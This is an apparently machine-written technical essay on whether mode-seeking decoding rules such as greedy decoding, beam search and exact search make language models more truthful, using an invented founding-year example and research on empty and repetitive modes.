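# Whether mode-seeking decoding makes language models more or less truthful

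## Decoding rules, most probable outputs and what counts as truthful

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a question, and assigns a probability to every text that could follow. A decoding rule is the procedure that uses these probabilities to produce the one text that the user reads. Some decoding rules draw at random, so the same question can get a different reply each time. Others aim for the most probable output, called the mode of the distribution, and are known as mode-seeking decoding.

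Mode-seeking rules might make a model more truthful, because a model that learned from mostly accurate text should give a true statement more probability than any particular error, and a random draw will sometimes land on one of the errors. But the training objective rewards resemblance to existing text and has no term for truth, so a common enough misconception can also be highly probable. Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability means "typical, not correct".

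Both arguments use terms that are ambiguous. "The most probable output" can mean three different things, and each can refer to a different text for the same question. "Truthful" also has several meanings, and a decoding rule that does well on one can do badly on another.

### From next tokens to whole outputs

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. At each step the model computes a score for every token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores. One special token ends the text.

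The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and everything written so far. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the output, end marker included, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. Language models depend on it because there are too many possible texts to list a probability for each. By Aboulalaâ's count, there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, but a hundred next-token distributions of about 50,000 numbers each are enough to determine the probability of any one of them.

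An invented example will make the rules concrete. A user asks for the founding year of a company, and the true year is 1912. The model gives complete outputs these probabilities:

| Complete output | Probability |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.20 |
| "1921" | 0.16 |
| "1912" | 0.14 |
| "It was founded in 1912" | 0.12 |
| "In 1912" | 0.10 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 |
| "It was founded in 1921" | 0.04 |
| Nineteen others at 0.01 each | 0.19 |

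Each of the nineteen others opens with a different word and gives a different wrong year. We assume that "19", "12" and "21" are each one token.

The next-token probabilities follow from the table. At the first step, "19" has probability 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30 because two outputs begin with it. The end marker, which would leave the output empty, has 0.20, "It" has 0.16, "In" has 0.10 and "I" has 0.05. After "19", "21" has probability 0.16 / 0.30, or about 0.53, and "12" has about 0.47. By the chain rule, multiplying 0.30 by 0.53 gives the 0.16 for "1921".

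### The rules

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. In the example, it picks "19" over the end marker, then "21" over "12", and then stops, which gives the wrong answer, "1921". The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) classifies greedy decoding as an approximation to a search for the most probable text. The approximation is rough because greedy decoding never revises an earlier choice. The method is also repeatable and takes little compute, which helps to explain its popularity.

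Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs, extends each by every possible token, keeps the most probable results, and repeats, finally returning the most probable complete output it has found. With a beam of two, the first step keeps "19" at 0.30 and the empty output, already complete, at 0.20, and drops "It" at 0.16. At the second step, "19" splits into "1921" at 0.16 and "1912" at 0.14. Neither can overtake the empty output, because each further token multiplies the probability by at most one, so the search returns the empty output. This is more probable than the text greedy decoding would find, but less useful as a reply. Real models do this often enough that researchers have named it the inadequacy of the mode.

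A common fix is to divide the logarithm of an output's probability by its length, which removes the built-in advantage of short texts. The empty output, which consists of the end marker alone, then scores −1.61, while the seven-token "It was founded in 1912" scores −0.30, the highest of the outputs spelled out in the table. But the false "It was founded in 1921" scores −0.46 and beats the bare, correct "1912" at −0.66, so the correction favours longer sentences whether or not they are accurate. A beam search of width two would reach neither full sentence, because it drops "It" at the first step.

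Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Plain, or "ancestral", sampling leaves those probabilities unadjusted, so it produces each complete output with the probability in the table. One sample therefore gives the year 1912 with probability 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.36. It gives 1921 with probability 0.20, one of the other wrong years with probability 0.19, and no year with probability 0.25.

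Plain sampling is weak because it can draw from what Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together receive more probability than they should. Aboulalaâ considers a case where the tail holds 3% of the probability at every step. Over 500 tokens, the model is almost certain to draw from the tail at least once, and it then has to continue from whatever token it drew. Over a three-token answer, the risk is about 9%. The case against plain sampling is therefore much stronger for long texts than for short factual answers.

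Temperature adjusts how far sampling strays from the leading tokens. If z(v) is the model's score for token v, sampling at temperature T uses the probabilities

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. This amounts to raising each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 nothing changes. Above 1 the distribution flattens, below 1 it sharpens, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy decoding, which is why people use "temperature zero" and "greedy" interchangeably.

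In the example, accuracy rises and then falls as the temperature is lowered. The chance of getting the right answer, 1912, rises from 0.36 to 0.42 at T = 0.5, then drops to 0.33 at T = 0.2, where the chance of getting 1921 is 0.56. At T = 0 the model never outputs 1912. Accuracy rises at first because the scattered wrong years lose nearly all their probability. It then falls because the wrong continuation after "19" is slightly more probable than the right one, and a low temperature magnifies that difference.

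Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, cuts off the tail. Holtzman and colleagues define the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The rule discards every other token, divides the remaining probabilities by their total, and samples from the result. The nucleus may hold only one token at a step where that token dominates, and hundreds where many continuations are reasonable. Typical values of p are 0.9 to 0.95, but a lower value shows the effect better in such a small example. With p = 0.7, the nucleus at the first step contains "19", the end marker, "It" and "In", and the chance of getting 1912 rises to 0.53. All nineteen scattered errors disappear, and so does "I don't know", because its first token is too improbable to be in the nucleus.

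Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the candidate with the highest average similarity to the model's possible outputs, which in practice are represented by a set of samples. If similarity is 1 when two outputs name the same year and 0 otherwise, MBR chooses an output that gives 1912, with a score of 0.36.

Commercial systems offer only some of these decoding rules. According to Aboulalaâ, by 2026 conversational systems no longer used beam search and normally sampled with a temperature and a nucleus cut-off. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs set the temperature to 1.0 by default, while DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus cut-off of p = 0.95. Several frontier models can only be run at their default settings, so users cannot always choose greedy decoding.

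### Three meanings of "most probable"

Three different outputs could reasonably be called "the most probable output". The greedy path is the text produced by taking the most probable token at each step, which in the example gives the false answer "1921". The string-level mode is the single most probable sequence of tokens, here the empty output. The answer-level mode is the answer with the highest total probability across all its wordings. Here it is the true answer, 1912, with a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for 1921.

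Greedy decoding can miss the most probable string even when strings are only two tokens long. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give strings over the letters a and b these probabilities: ab 0.40, ba 0.25, bb 0.25 and aa zero. (The figures add up to 0.90, but this does not affect the comparison.) The first token is b with probability 0.50 and a with probability 0.40, so greedy decoding starts with b and produces a string of probability 0.25 instead of ab.

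Their larger point is that lowering the temperature is not the same as sharpening the distribution over complete texts, though they say it is commonly believed to be. Sharpening raises the probability of each complete text to a power and rescales. Temperature applies the power one token at a time, after adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that token could lead to. A token with many less probable continuations can therefore beat a token with one highly probable continuation. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, describes temperature as normalising locally and sharpening as normalising globally.

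In the founding-year example, squaring the probabilities of complete outputs raises the share of the empty output from 0.20 to 0.35 and leaves it the most probable. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the next-token probabilities instead, which puts "1921" first at 0.30 and the empty output second at 0.24. In the limit, the first operation always returns the empty output, while the second always returns "1921". An experiment at temperature zero is thus evidence about the greedy path, but whether it is also evidence about the string-level mode depends on the model and the question.

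The gap between strings and answers has a different cause. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of the same answer compete for a finite amount of probability. In their example, the language model GPT-3 is asked to choose the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" becomes the more probable option when "USA" is reworded as "U.S. of A." They also note that generic replies such as "I don't know" often receive high probability because they fit almost any question.

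*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a bound on the effect of this competition in multiple-choice questions. If the total probability of all strings outside the listed choices is smaller than the gap between the top two choices, competition between wordings cannot change which choice comes first. For the bare strings "1912" and "1921", the gap is 0.02 and other strings hold 0.70 of the probability, so the bound does not rule out a change. Competition does reverse the order here, making "1921" the more probable string even though it is the less probable answer.

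Nobody can add up the probabilities of every wording of an answer in a real model, so researchers estimate the answer-level mode, usually by drawing samples and counting. This is fairly easy for short factual answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and found that 30 to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when the answers were short. A beam contains each string only once, so counting its entries would give a rare wording as much weight as a common one. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues therefore weight each entry by its probability.

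The same idea works on the founding year. A beam of five ends with the empty output, "1921", "1912", "It was founded in 1912" and "In 1912". From the same search results, returning the top entry gives the user a blank, while adding up the probabilities by year gives 1912.

Finding the answer-level mode requires deciding which outputs express the same answer. This is trivial for a year but not for a twenty-sentence biography, because two versions may agree on the birthplace and disagree on the career, and there may be no single "answer" whose wordings could be added up. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the sum must also include all the reasoning paths that end in the same answer. Even then, adding up wordings corrects only for the way probability splits between strings. If the two years in the table were swapped, the answer-level mode would be 1921, with the same lead.

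### What counts as truthful

The sense of truthfulness that matters for comparing decoding rules is the narrow one of not asserting falsehoods. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for AI systems, distinguishes this from honesty, which it defines as not asserting anything that the system does not believe, and from a broader ideal that includes being clear, informative and open about the limits of one's knowledge. With the narrow sense, one can check an output against the facts without a theory of what, if anything, a program believes. A system can also always meet this narrow standard by saying nothing.

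In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) test truthfulness with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They count an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. They note that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful, so they score informativeness separately. They compare truthfulness and informativeness to precision, the share of a search's results that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant items that the search finds.

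Their results show why the second score is necessary. With the default prompt and greedy decoding, the largest GPT-3 model answered 20.4% of the questions truthfully. With a prompt that told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the figure rose to 58.1%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the gain came from uninformative replies. The smallest model in the comparison, a 60-million-parameter version of the question-answering model UnifiedQA, was truthful on 58.0% of the questions, almost the same as GPT-3's best result, but both truthful and informative on only 8.0%.

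Accuracy about the world is therefore a stricter standard than truthfulness, because the model has to answer, and answer correctly. Faithfulness, by contrast, means agreement with a document the user has supplied. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary saying the regulator rejected it is unfaithful. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that researchers should measure factuality, which is judged against established knowledge of the world, separately from hallucination, which is judged against the user's input and the training data.

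An answer can be faithful but false, or true but unfaithful. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) explains the difference. A test of faithfulness counts an error whenever the reference fails to support a claim, while a test of factual correctness counts an error only when a claim is untrue. A true detail that the reference omits therefore fails the first test and passes the second. When the reference is wrong, a false claim can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the user attaches a company brochure with a misprint, 1921, and suppose for simplicity that the model's probabilities stay as they were. Greedy decoding's "1921" is now faithful but false, while the answer-level mode, 1912, is true but unfaithful.

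The table below compares the decoding rules on the question without the brochure. An output counts as truthful if it contains no false statement, so the "Truthful" column includes both outputs that give the right year and outputs that give no year.

| Rule | Right year | Wrong year | No year | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam of two | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
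| Plain sampling | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Adding up wordings | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The numbers are invented, so the ranking can't be applied to real models, but the measures can rank decoding rules differently there too. Switching from plain sampling to a beam of two raises truthfulness from 0.61 to 1.00 and lowers accuracy from 0.36 to zero. The nucleus cut-off does better than plain sampling on both measures, but it also removes the only explicit admission of ignorance among the outputs. A study that reports only one measure could recommend or reject the beam of two, and either verdict would be correct for that measure.

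The beam's perfect score deserves some suspicion. An empty output asserts nothing, so it is neither true nor false, and it counts as truthful only because the definition requires nothing more than the absence of falsehoods. Looping text is also neither true nor false if the loop starts before any claim is complete. If the loop starts later, the text is as true or false as whatever came before it, because the repetitions add nothing. In one sample that Holtzman and colleagues print, beam search names the journal that published a study and the Mexican university whose researchers conducted it, then repeats the university's name until the text breaks off. A reader could check those two details but never learns what the study found. Lin and colleagues give a reply with no truth value, such as a bare "No" to the question why veins appear blue, a truth score of 0.5, and they count any score of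 0.5 or more as truthful. The same reply gets zero for informativeness. "I have no comment" gets full marks for truth, and 0.1 for informativeness if the question has an answer. If the question has none, as when someone asks in 2021 who won the presidential election of 2032, it gets full marks for both. A blank could never merit full marks for informativeness, because it is the same whether or not the question has an answer.

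## The most probable text turns out to be empty or repetitive (2019 to 2023)

If a language model gives good text a high probability, a search that finds more probable text should find better text. Translation researchers had particular reason to expect this. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that older statistical translation systems explored very large numbers of candidates, while neural systems used beam search, which looks crude by comparison. One would therefore expect most bad translations to be search errors, where the decoder fails to find the most probable output. The alternative is a model error, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one.

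In the survey's English–German experiment, widening the beam improved translation quality up to a beam of ten, but beyond that quality fell as the translations became too short. This suggests that search errors were not the main problem.

### Finding the true mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated search errors from model errors by finding the string-level mode. One can prove that an output is the most probable without examining every candidate. There are far too many candidates to list, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes a direct search through them as infeasible.

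The proof relies on the fact that a text's probability cannot rise as it gets longer. Once the search has found a complete output with probability q, it can discard any partial output with a probability below q, along with all its continuations. Stahlberg and Byrne take their first q from beam search. They then extend one partial output for as long as its probability stays above q, back up, and try the next. Whenever the search finds a more probable complete output, q rises to that output's probability, and the search can discard more partial outputs.

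In the founding-year example, the empty output has probability 0.20, so it is more probable than any output beginning with "It" (0.16), "In" (0.10) or "I" (0.05), and than any of the nineteen scattered wrong years. The first token "19" has a higher probability, 0.30, but its two continuations bring the probability down to 0.16 and 0.14. Two next-token distributions are therefore enough to prove that the most probable output is empty.

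The method scales better than one might expect from the size of the vocabulary. Different openings of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most one, and at most 1/q of them can have a probability of q or more. If q is one in 10,000, the search never has to keep more than 10,000 openings of any length.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model. BLEU, the quality score in the table, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

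| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search worked well because it usually missed the most probable translation, and even a beam of 100 missed it for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that neural translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", a conclusion they found highly unsatisfactory.

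The problem appeared in several model designs. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional network, and 25.8% with a larger and heavily optimised version of the standard design. Long sentences were affected most, and nearly all of those above 40 tokens had an empty mode.

Good translations can still rank near the top. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extended exact search to the ten or twenty most probable outputs. In its worked example, the empty translation ranks first, two other very short ones rank sixth and ninth, and the best translation ranks tenth. Most of the ten begin much like the human translation. In this case, the model's top candidates included suitable wording but were poorly ordered.

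### Repetition in longer texts

A translation has to follow its source, which limits the model's freedom. Holtzman and colleagues studied a more open-ended task, continuing a web page from its opening. They used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, and compared each decoding rule's output with human writing.

One of their measures is perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was one in twelve. Another is the share of passages that end in a loop, meaning a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row.

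| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

These figures suggest that the search was not at fault. If beam search had missed better text, that text would have been more probable than what it returned, but human writing was much less probable per token. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this gap is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row. They therefore doubted that larger models trained to predict the next word would solve the problem.

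They also found that loops sustain themselves because each time a phrase repeats, the model gives a higher probability to repeating it again. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the tendency to loop to the training data. They report a strong correlation between repetition in the data and loops in the output, and they greatly reduced the loops by selectively dropping attention to repeated words during training. The two accounts are compatible, since the training data could create the tendency that then reinforces itself during generation. Loops still occur in some current reasoning models.

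But a loop is usually not the most probable string. A 200-token passage with a perplexity of 1.50 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. That is far higher than the 10⁻²¹⁹ of a human passage with a perplexity of 12.38, but stopping immediately is more probable still if its probability exceeds 10⁻³⁵. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL stopped right after the prompt with beams of 64 or more. Loops are therefore evidence about greedy decoding and narrow beams, and a more thorough search produces empty text instead.

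### How little probability the mode holds

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty modes as a failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which seeks the string-level mode. They argued that a model can spread its probability sensibly over thousands of good translations while one bad string is slightly more probable than any one of them. They concluded that one should look at many samples to judge what a model has learned.

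They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 plain samples for every sentence. On sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations among those samples covered only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair and direction. On text in Sinhala and Nepali that was less similar to the training data, they covered less than 1%. For up to 87.3% of these sentences, all 1,000 samples were different, so counting repeats would not have identified the most probable translation.

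Empty translations were rare. In the test domain, they appeared for between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences, and for those sentences an average of 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. The most probable output can therefore appear only about once in a thousand samples. Beam search outputs could be even rarer. The 1,000 samples included the beam search translation for only 4.8% to 8.4% of the Sinhala and Nepali test sentences.

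Eikema and Aziz also compared the samples with human translations. The samples were reasonably close to them in length, word frequencies and word order. The beam search outputs were usually too short and matched the human translations less well on nearly every statistic. This is good evidence that the models had learned more about translation than their modes suggest.

A set of samples can have the right average length and vocabulary even if many of the individual sentences are wrong, so matching these statistics doesn't show that a single sample is a good translation. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, single samples never beat beam search on average and trailed it by as much as 14.4 points. Eikema and Aziz therefore recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses the whole set of samples to choose one.

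### Why a sample almost never hits the mode

The most probable outcome can also be very rare. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, since heads is more likely on every toss, but the probability of that sequence is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, with a combined probability of 13%. Sequences with 85 to 95 heads account for about 94% of the probability. So 100 tosses will almost certainly include some tails, even though all heads is the most probable single sequence.

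Information theory describes this with the typical set. The information content of a sequence is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy rate is the average information per symbol, here 0.47 bits per toss. The typical set contains the sequences whose information per symbol is within a small margin ε of the entropy rate. The all-heads sequence has only 0.15 bits per toss, so it is outside the typical set for any margin below 0.32. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) explains that, for any ε above zero, the typical set holds at least 1 − ε of the total probability once the sequences are long enough. The same result holds for more complicated processes that have an entropy rate.

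This explains why samples rarely coincide with the mode, but not why the mode should be bad, since there is nothing wrong with 100 heads. Aboulalaâ separately argues for avoiding the mode because a text with the most predictable word at every step gives the reader almost no information. That is a good reason to avoid beam search when writing a novel, but a weaker one when answering a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the predictable word is the one the reader needs.

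Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), gives an example in which the mode is atypical, but whether that is a problem depends on the kind of text. Each position in a four-word sentence holds either one common word, with probability 10%, or one of 90 rare words, with probability 1% each. About 66% of sentences consist entirely of rare words, yet the mode has the common word in every position. This is a poor result for anyone who wants lively prose, but Yoshida suggests that the plain version may be preferable for a technical manual.

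Typical text can also be poor. Plain sampling draws from the model's typical set almost by definition, yet *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that people often find the results incoherent. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) calls this a paradox, because decoding rules that steer towards the typical set should be unnecessary if sampling already lands there. The perplexities measured by Holtzman and colleagues suggest an explanation. GPT-2's plain samples had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, so text typical of the model differed from typical human writing.

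### How rare noise can decide the mode

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) propose a reason why the most probable string can be empty even when a model has learned its training distribution perfectly. They attribute it to low-entropy distractors, which are bad outputs that occur very rarely but always in the same form or one of a few forms.

Suppose a request has N good responses, all equally probable. A fraction ε of the training examples is faulty, and each faulty example contains one of M bad responses, also equally probable. A perfect model reproduces these frequencies. Each good response then has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one has ε/M. A bad response is the mode when

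ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which rearranges to ε > M/(M + N).

With 10 bad responses and 20 good ones, the threshold is 10/30, so the mode is good as long as less than a third of the data is faulty. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts and still 10 bad ones, the threshold drops to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one training example in a trillion is faulty, the mode of a perfect model is a faulty abstract, although sampling from the model would produce one only about once in a trillion draws.

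A blank translation can be the most probable output because good translations divide their probability among many acceptable wordings. Longer sentences usually have more acceptable translations, so the probability of a blank would have to fall exponentially with length to keep it from becoming the most probable output. In the Chinese–English model that Yoshida tested, it fell only from about 10 in 100,000 for short sentences to 9 in 100,000 for long ones. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most probable output was blank for nearly all long sentences.

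Real training data contains faults of this kind. Yoshida found that about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs in Europarl, a widely used collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament, have a German text but an empty English one. That is about one in 256, or 2⁸, so an empty output is more probable than any single good translation once the translator faces more than about eight independent two-way choices of wording.

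Removing the empty pairs might not be enough, because Europarl also contains truncated translations, such as "And" for a German sentence that means "And the lyrics continue:". A model trained on texts that end too early after one word could reasonably generalise to texts that end after none. Untranslated copies in the training data can also make translations worse. Yoshida cites a 2018 experiment by Myle Ott and colleagues in which 1% of the training translations were copies of the source sentence, and the BLEU score with a beam of 20 fell by 3.3 points.

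Random spelling errors have the opposite effect. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel imagine a collection of perfect 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelt. A sample from a perfect model has ten errors on average, and the chance that it has none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, the same 0.003% as for the 100 heads. The mode has no errors, because the correct spelling of every word is more probable than any misspelling. The mode is as untypical as before, but much better than a sample.

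The same arithmetic applies to factual errors, although the paper doesn't discuss them. The mode can be correct when mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, like the nineteen other years in the founding-year example. But if the training data repeats one mistake in the same words, that mistake can be the string-level mode even when most of the data is right.

Actual models can still have errors. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on short stories, and it gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, although the story data was much cleaner than translation data. They attribute this to model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training. Their argument is that a bad mode doesn't by itself show that a model was badly trained. Eikema and Aziz agree, and the way to detect poor training is still to compare samples with the data.

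### Exact modes of larger models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel then looked for the modes of real models, including three with 7 billion parameters. The three were LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco. Instruction tuning is further training on example requests paired with full responses. Neither version had preference tuning. Exact search on models this large needed a new way to save memory, and the researchers believed they were the first to run such a search.

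| Model and task | Inputs | Mode is empty | Average probability of the empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese–English translation | 2,002 | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters), story endings | 1,571 | 28.7% | 4 to 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B, user requests | 1,000 | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca, user requests | 1,000 | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco, user requests | 1,000 | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

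The average in the last column is again a geometric mean. Sampling from LLaMA-7B would almost never produce an empty response, yet the empty response was the single most probable one for most of the requests. The empty output was several times more probable under GPT-2 than under LLaMA-7B, but it was the mode far less often. This is probably because GPT-2's task called for one short closing sentence, which allows fewer possibilities than an open request, so the most probable non-empty ending had a larger share of the probability.

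Increasing model size alone did not eliminate empty modes. Training on complete responses made them much rarer, but some other kinds of degenerate output remained. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 requests. Guanaco's mode was often a fragment of the request, and LLaMA's often repeated the whole request.

The most important result for truthfulness is that most of LLaMA's non-empty modes were responses to factual questions with a single answer. When the request was for the name of Google's email service, for example, the mode was "Gmail". That string had a probability of only about 0.6%, but no other string, including the empty one, was more probable. Similarly, Alpaca and Guanaco's empty modes generally occurred on open-ended requests, such as how to start explaining mathematics to children.

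The empty mode is therefore mainly a problem of open-ended tasks, and the 70.7% figure should not be applied to short factual questions. But factual questions can also have empty modes. LLaMA's mode was empty for why cats purr and for the purpose of a shot clock in basketball, both of which have factual answers about a sentence long. The paper reports what most of the non-empty modes were about, but not what share of factual questions had an empty mode.

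A mode that answers the question can also be wrong. The paper prints ten randomly chosen non-empty modes for each of the 7-billion-parameter models, and several are fluent and false:

- LLaMA's mode for whether cars can have an odd number of wheels is "No", although three-wheeled cars exist.
- Guanaco's mode for whether the band Daft Punk is still together is "Yes, they are". The band split up in 2021.
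- Guanaco's mode for the words of House Lannister, a family in *Game of Thrones*, is "A Lannister always pays his debts". That is the family's best-known saying, but its official words are "Hear Me Roar".
- Alpaca and Guanaco both name "Apache" by The Shadows as the first British instrumental to top the American charts. The reference answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados.

Alpaca's sentence about "Apache" had a probability of about 15%, which is very high for a complete sentence. None of these failures is empty or repetitive, so a filter for degenerate text would miss them all. Ten examples per model are too few to estimate an accuracy rate. The examples also show only the probability of individual strings, not the total probability of each answer across all its wordings. The other 85% of Alpaca's probability could in principle include enough sentences with "Telstar" to make it the more probable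 answer, but the paper did not test this.

### What lies beneath the empty mode

If the empty output is the only flaw in an otherwise sound distribution, excluding it should reveal good text. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel tested this by searching for length-conditional modes, the most probable outputs of exactly L tokens. Fixing the length rules out the empty output and removes the advantage that short texts have over long ones.

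One of their Chinese sentences reports that a bombing in a Thai tourist area had killed four people. The mode was empty, but the length-conditional modes were these:

| Length in tokens | Most probable translation of that length | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | "Four people died" | −9.22 |
| 6 | "Four people were killed." | −9.77 |
| 8 | "In Thailand, four people died." | −10.37 |
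| 10 | "A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people." | −10.63 |
| 12 | "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | −9.60 |

The twelve-token translation is accurate and nearly complete, and the empty one is only about five times as probable. The story model behaved similarly. The researchers printed 30 of its length-conditional modes, for randomly chosen stories, and judged all of them grammatical and relevant. They conclude that such modes are almost always good if the permitted length is long enough.

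In one exception among their own examples, the most probable ten-token translation of a sentence about Tata Steel possibly selling its Port Talbot plant is "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title unrelated to the source. It looks like the kind of distractor their theory describes, a stock phrase that has one fixed form and happens to be the required length. Fixing the length rules out empty translations but not other distractors.

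Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier tried something similar, with less encouraging results. When they required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the modes were only slightly longer than that minimum, because a minimum length still favours the shortest translations that meet it. When they fixed the length to exactly that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for a beam of ten, on the 48% of sentences for which the search was computationally feasible. This helped diagnose the problem but was not a usable method, because the length of the human translation isn't known in advance. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common remedy, brought exact search to 36.4 BLEU, slightly below ordinary beam search.

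Exact search under a length constraint is also expensive. The best output of a given length is often much less probable than the unrestricted mode, so the search can discard fewer branches. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel therefore stopped at twelve tokens. For longer outputs they changed beam search, adding a small classifier that estimates from a partial text whether the finished text will have some desired property. The score of a partial text becomes

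log p(text so far) + log p(property | text so far).

They tried this on LLaMA-7B, using a separate reward model to label which finished responses were good enough. Human raters preferred the new responses 55% of the time and the ordinary beam search responses 30.5% of the time; the rest were ties. The reward model also scored the new responses higher when ordinary beam search had produced some text, so the gain did not come only from avoiding blank responses.

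These results support the idea that a highly probable output can be fluent and relevant, which many had given up after 2019. They provide little evidence about whether such output is true, because the raters judged which response was better overall and the length-conditional modes were translations and stories. Yoshida acknowledges in the thesis that the approach is limited, since predicting whether a text will be empty should be much easier for a classifier than predicting whether it will be factual. A length constraint can also change what the text claims. In one story, a girl's parents offer her a puppy. In the most probable nine-token ending she picks a beagle, and the most probable five-token ending is "Kaylee cried."

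As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published exact modes for a language model larger than these, or for a preference-tuned one. Yoshida's thesis sketches what such a search might find. Suppose a chatbot's ideal distribution covers all the responses that human raters would give top marks. If a user asks for a sonnet, there are perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ good options, so each has a tiny probability. A refusal such as "I can't" would be the mode unless its probability were below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For that, either the original model's chance of producing the refusal or a rater's chance of giving it top marks by mistake would have to be less than one in a quadrillion.

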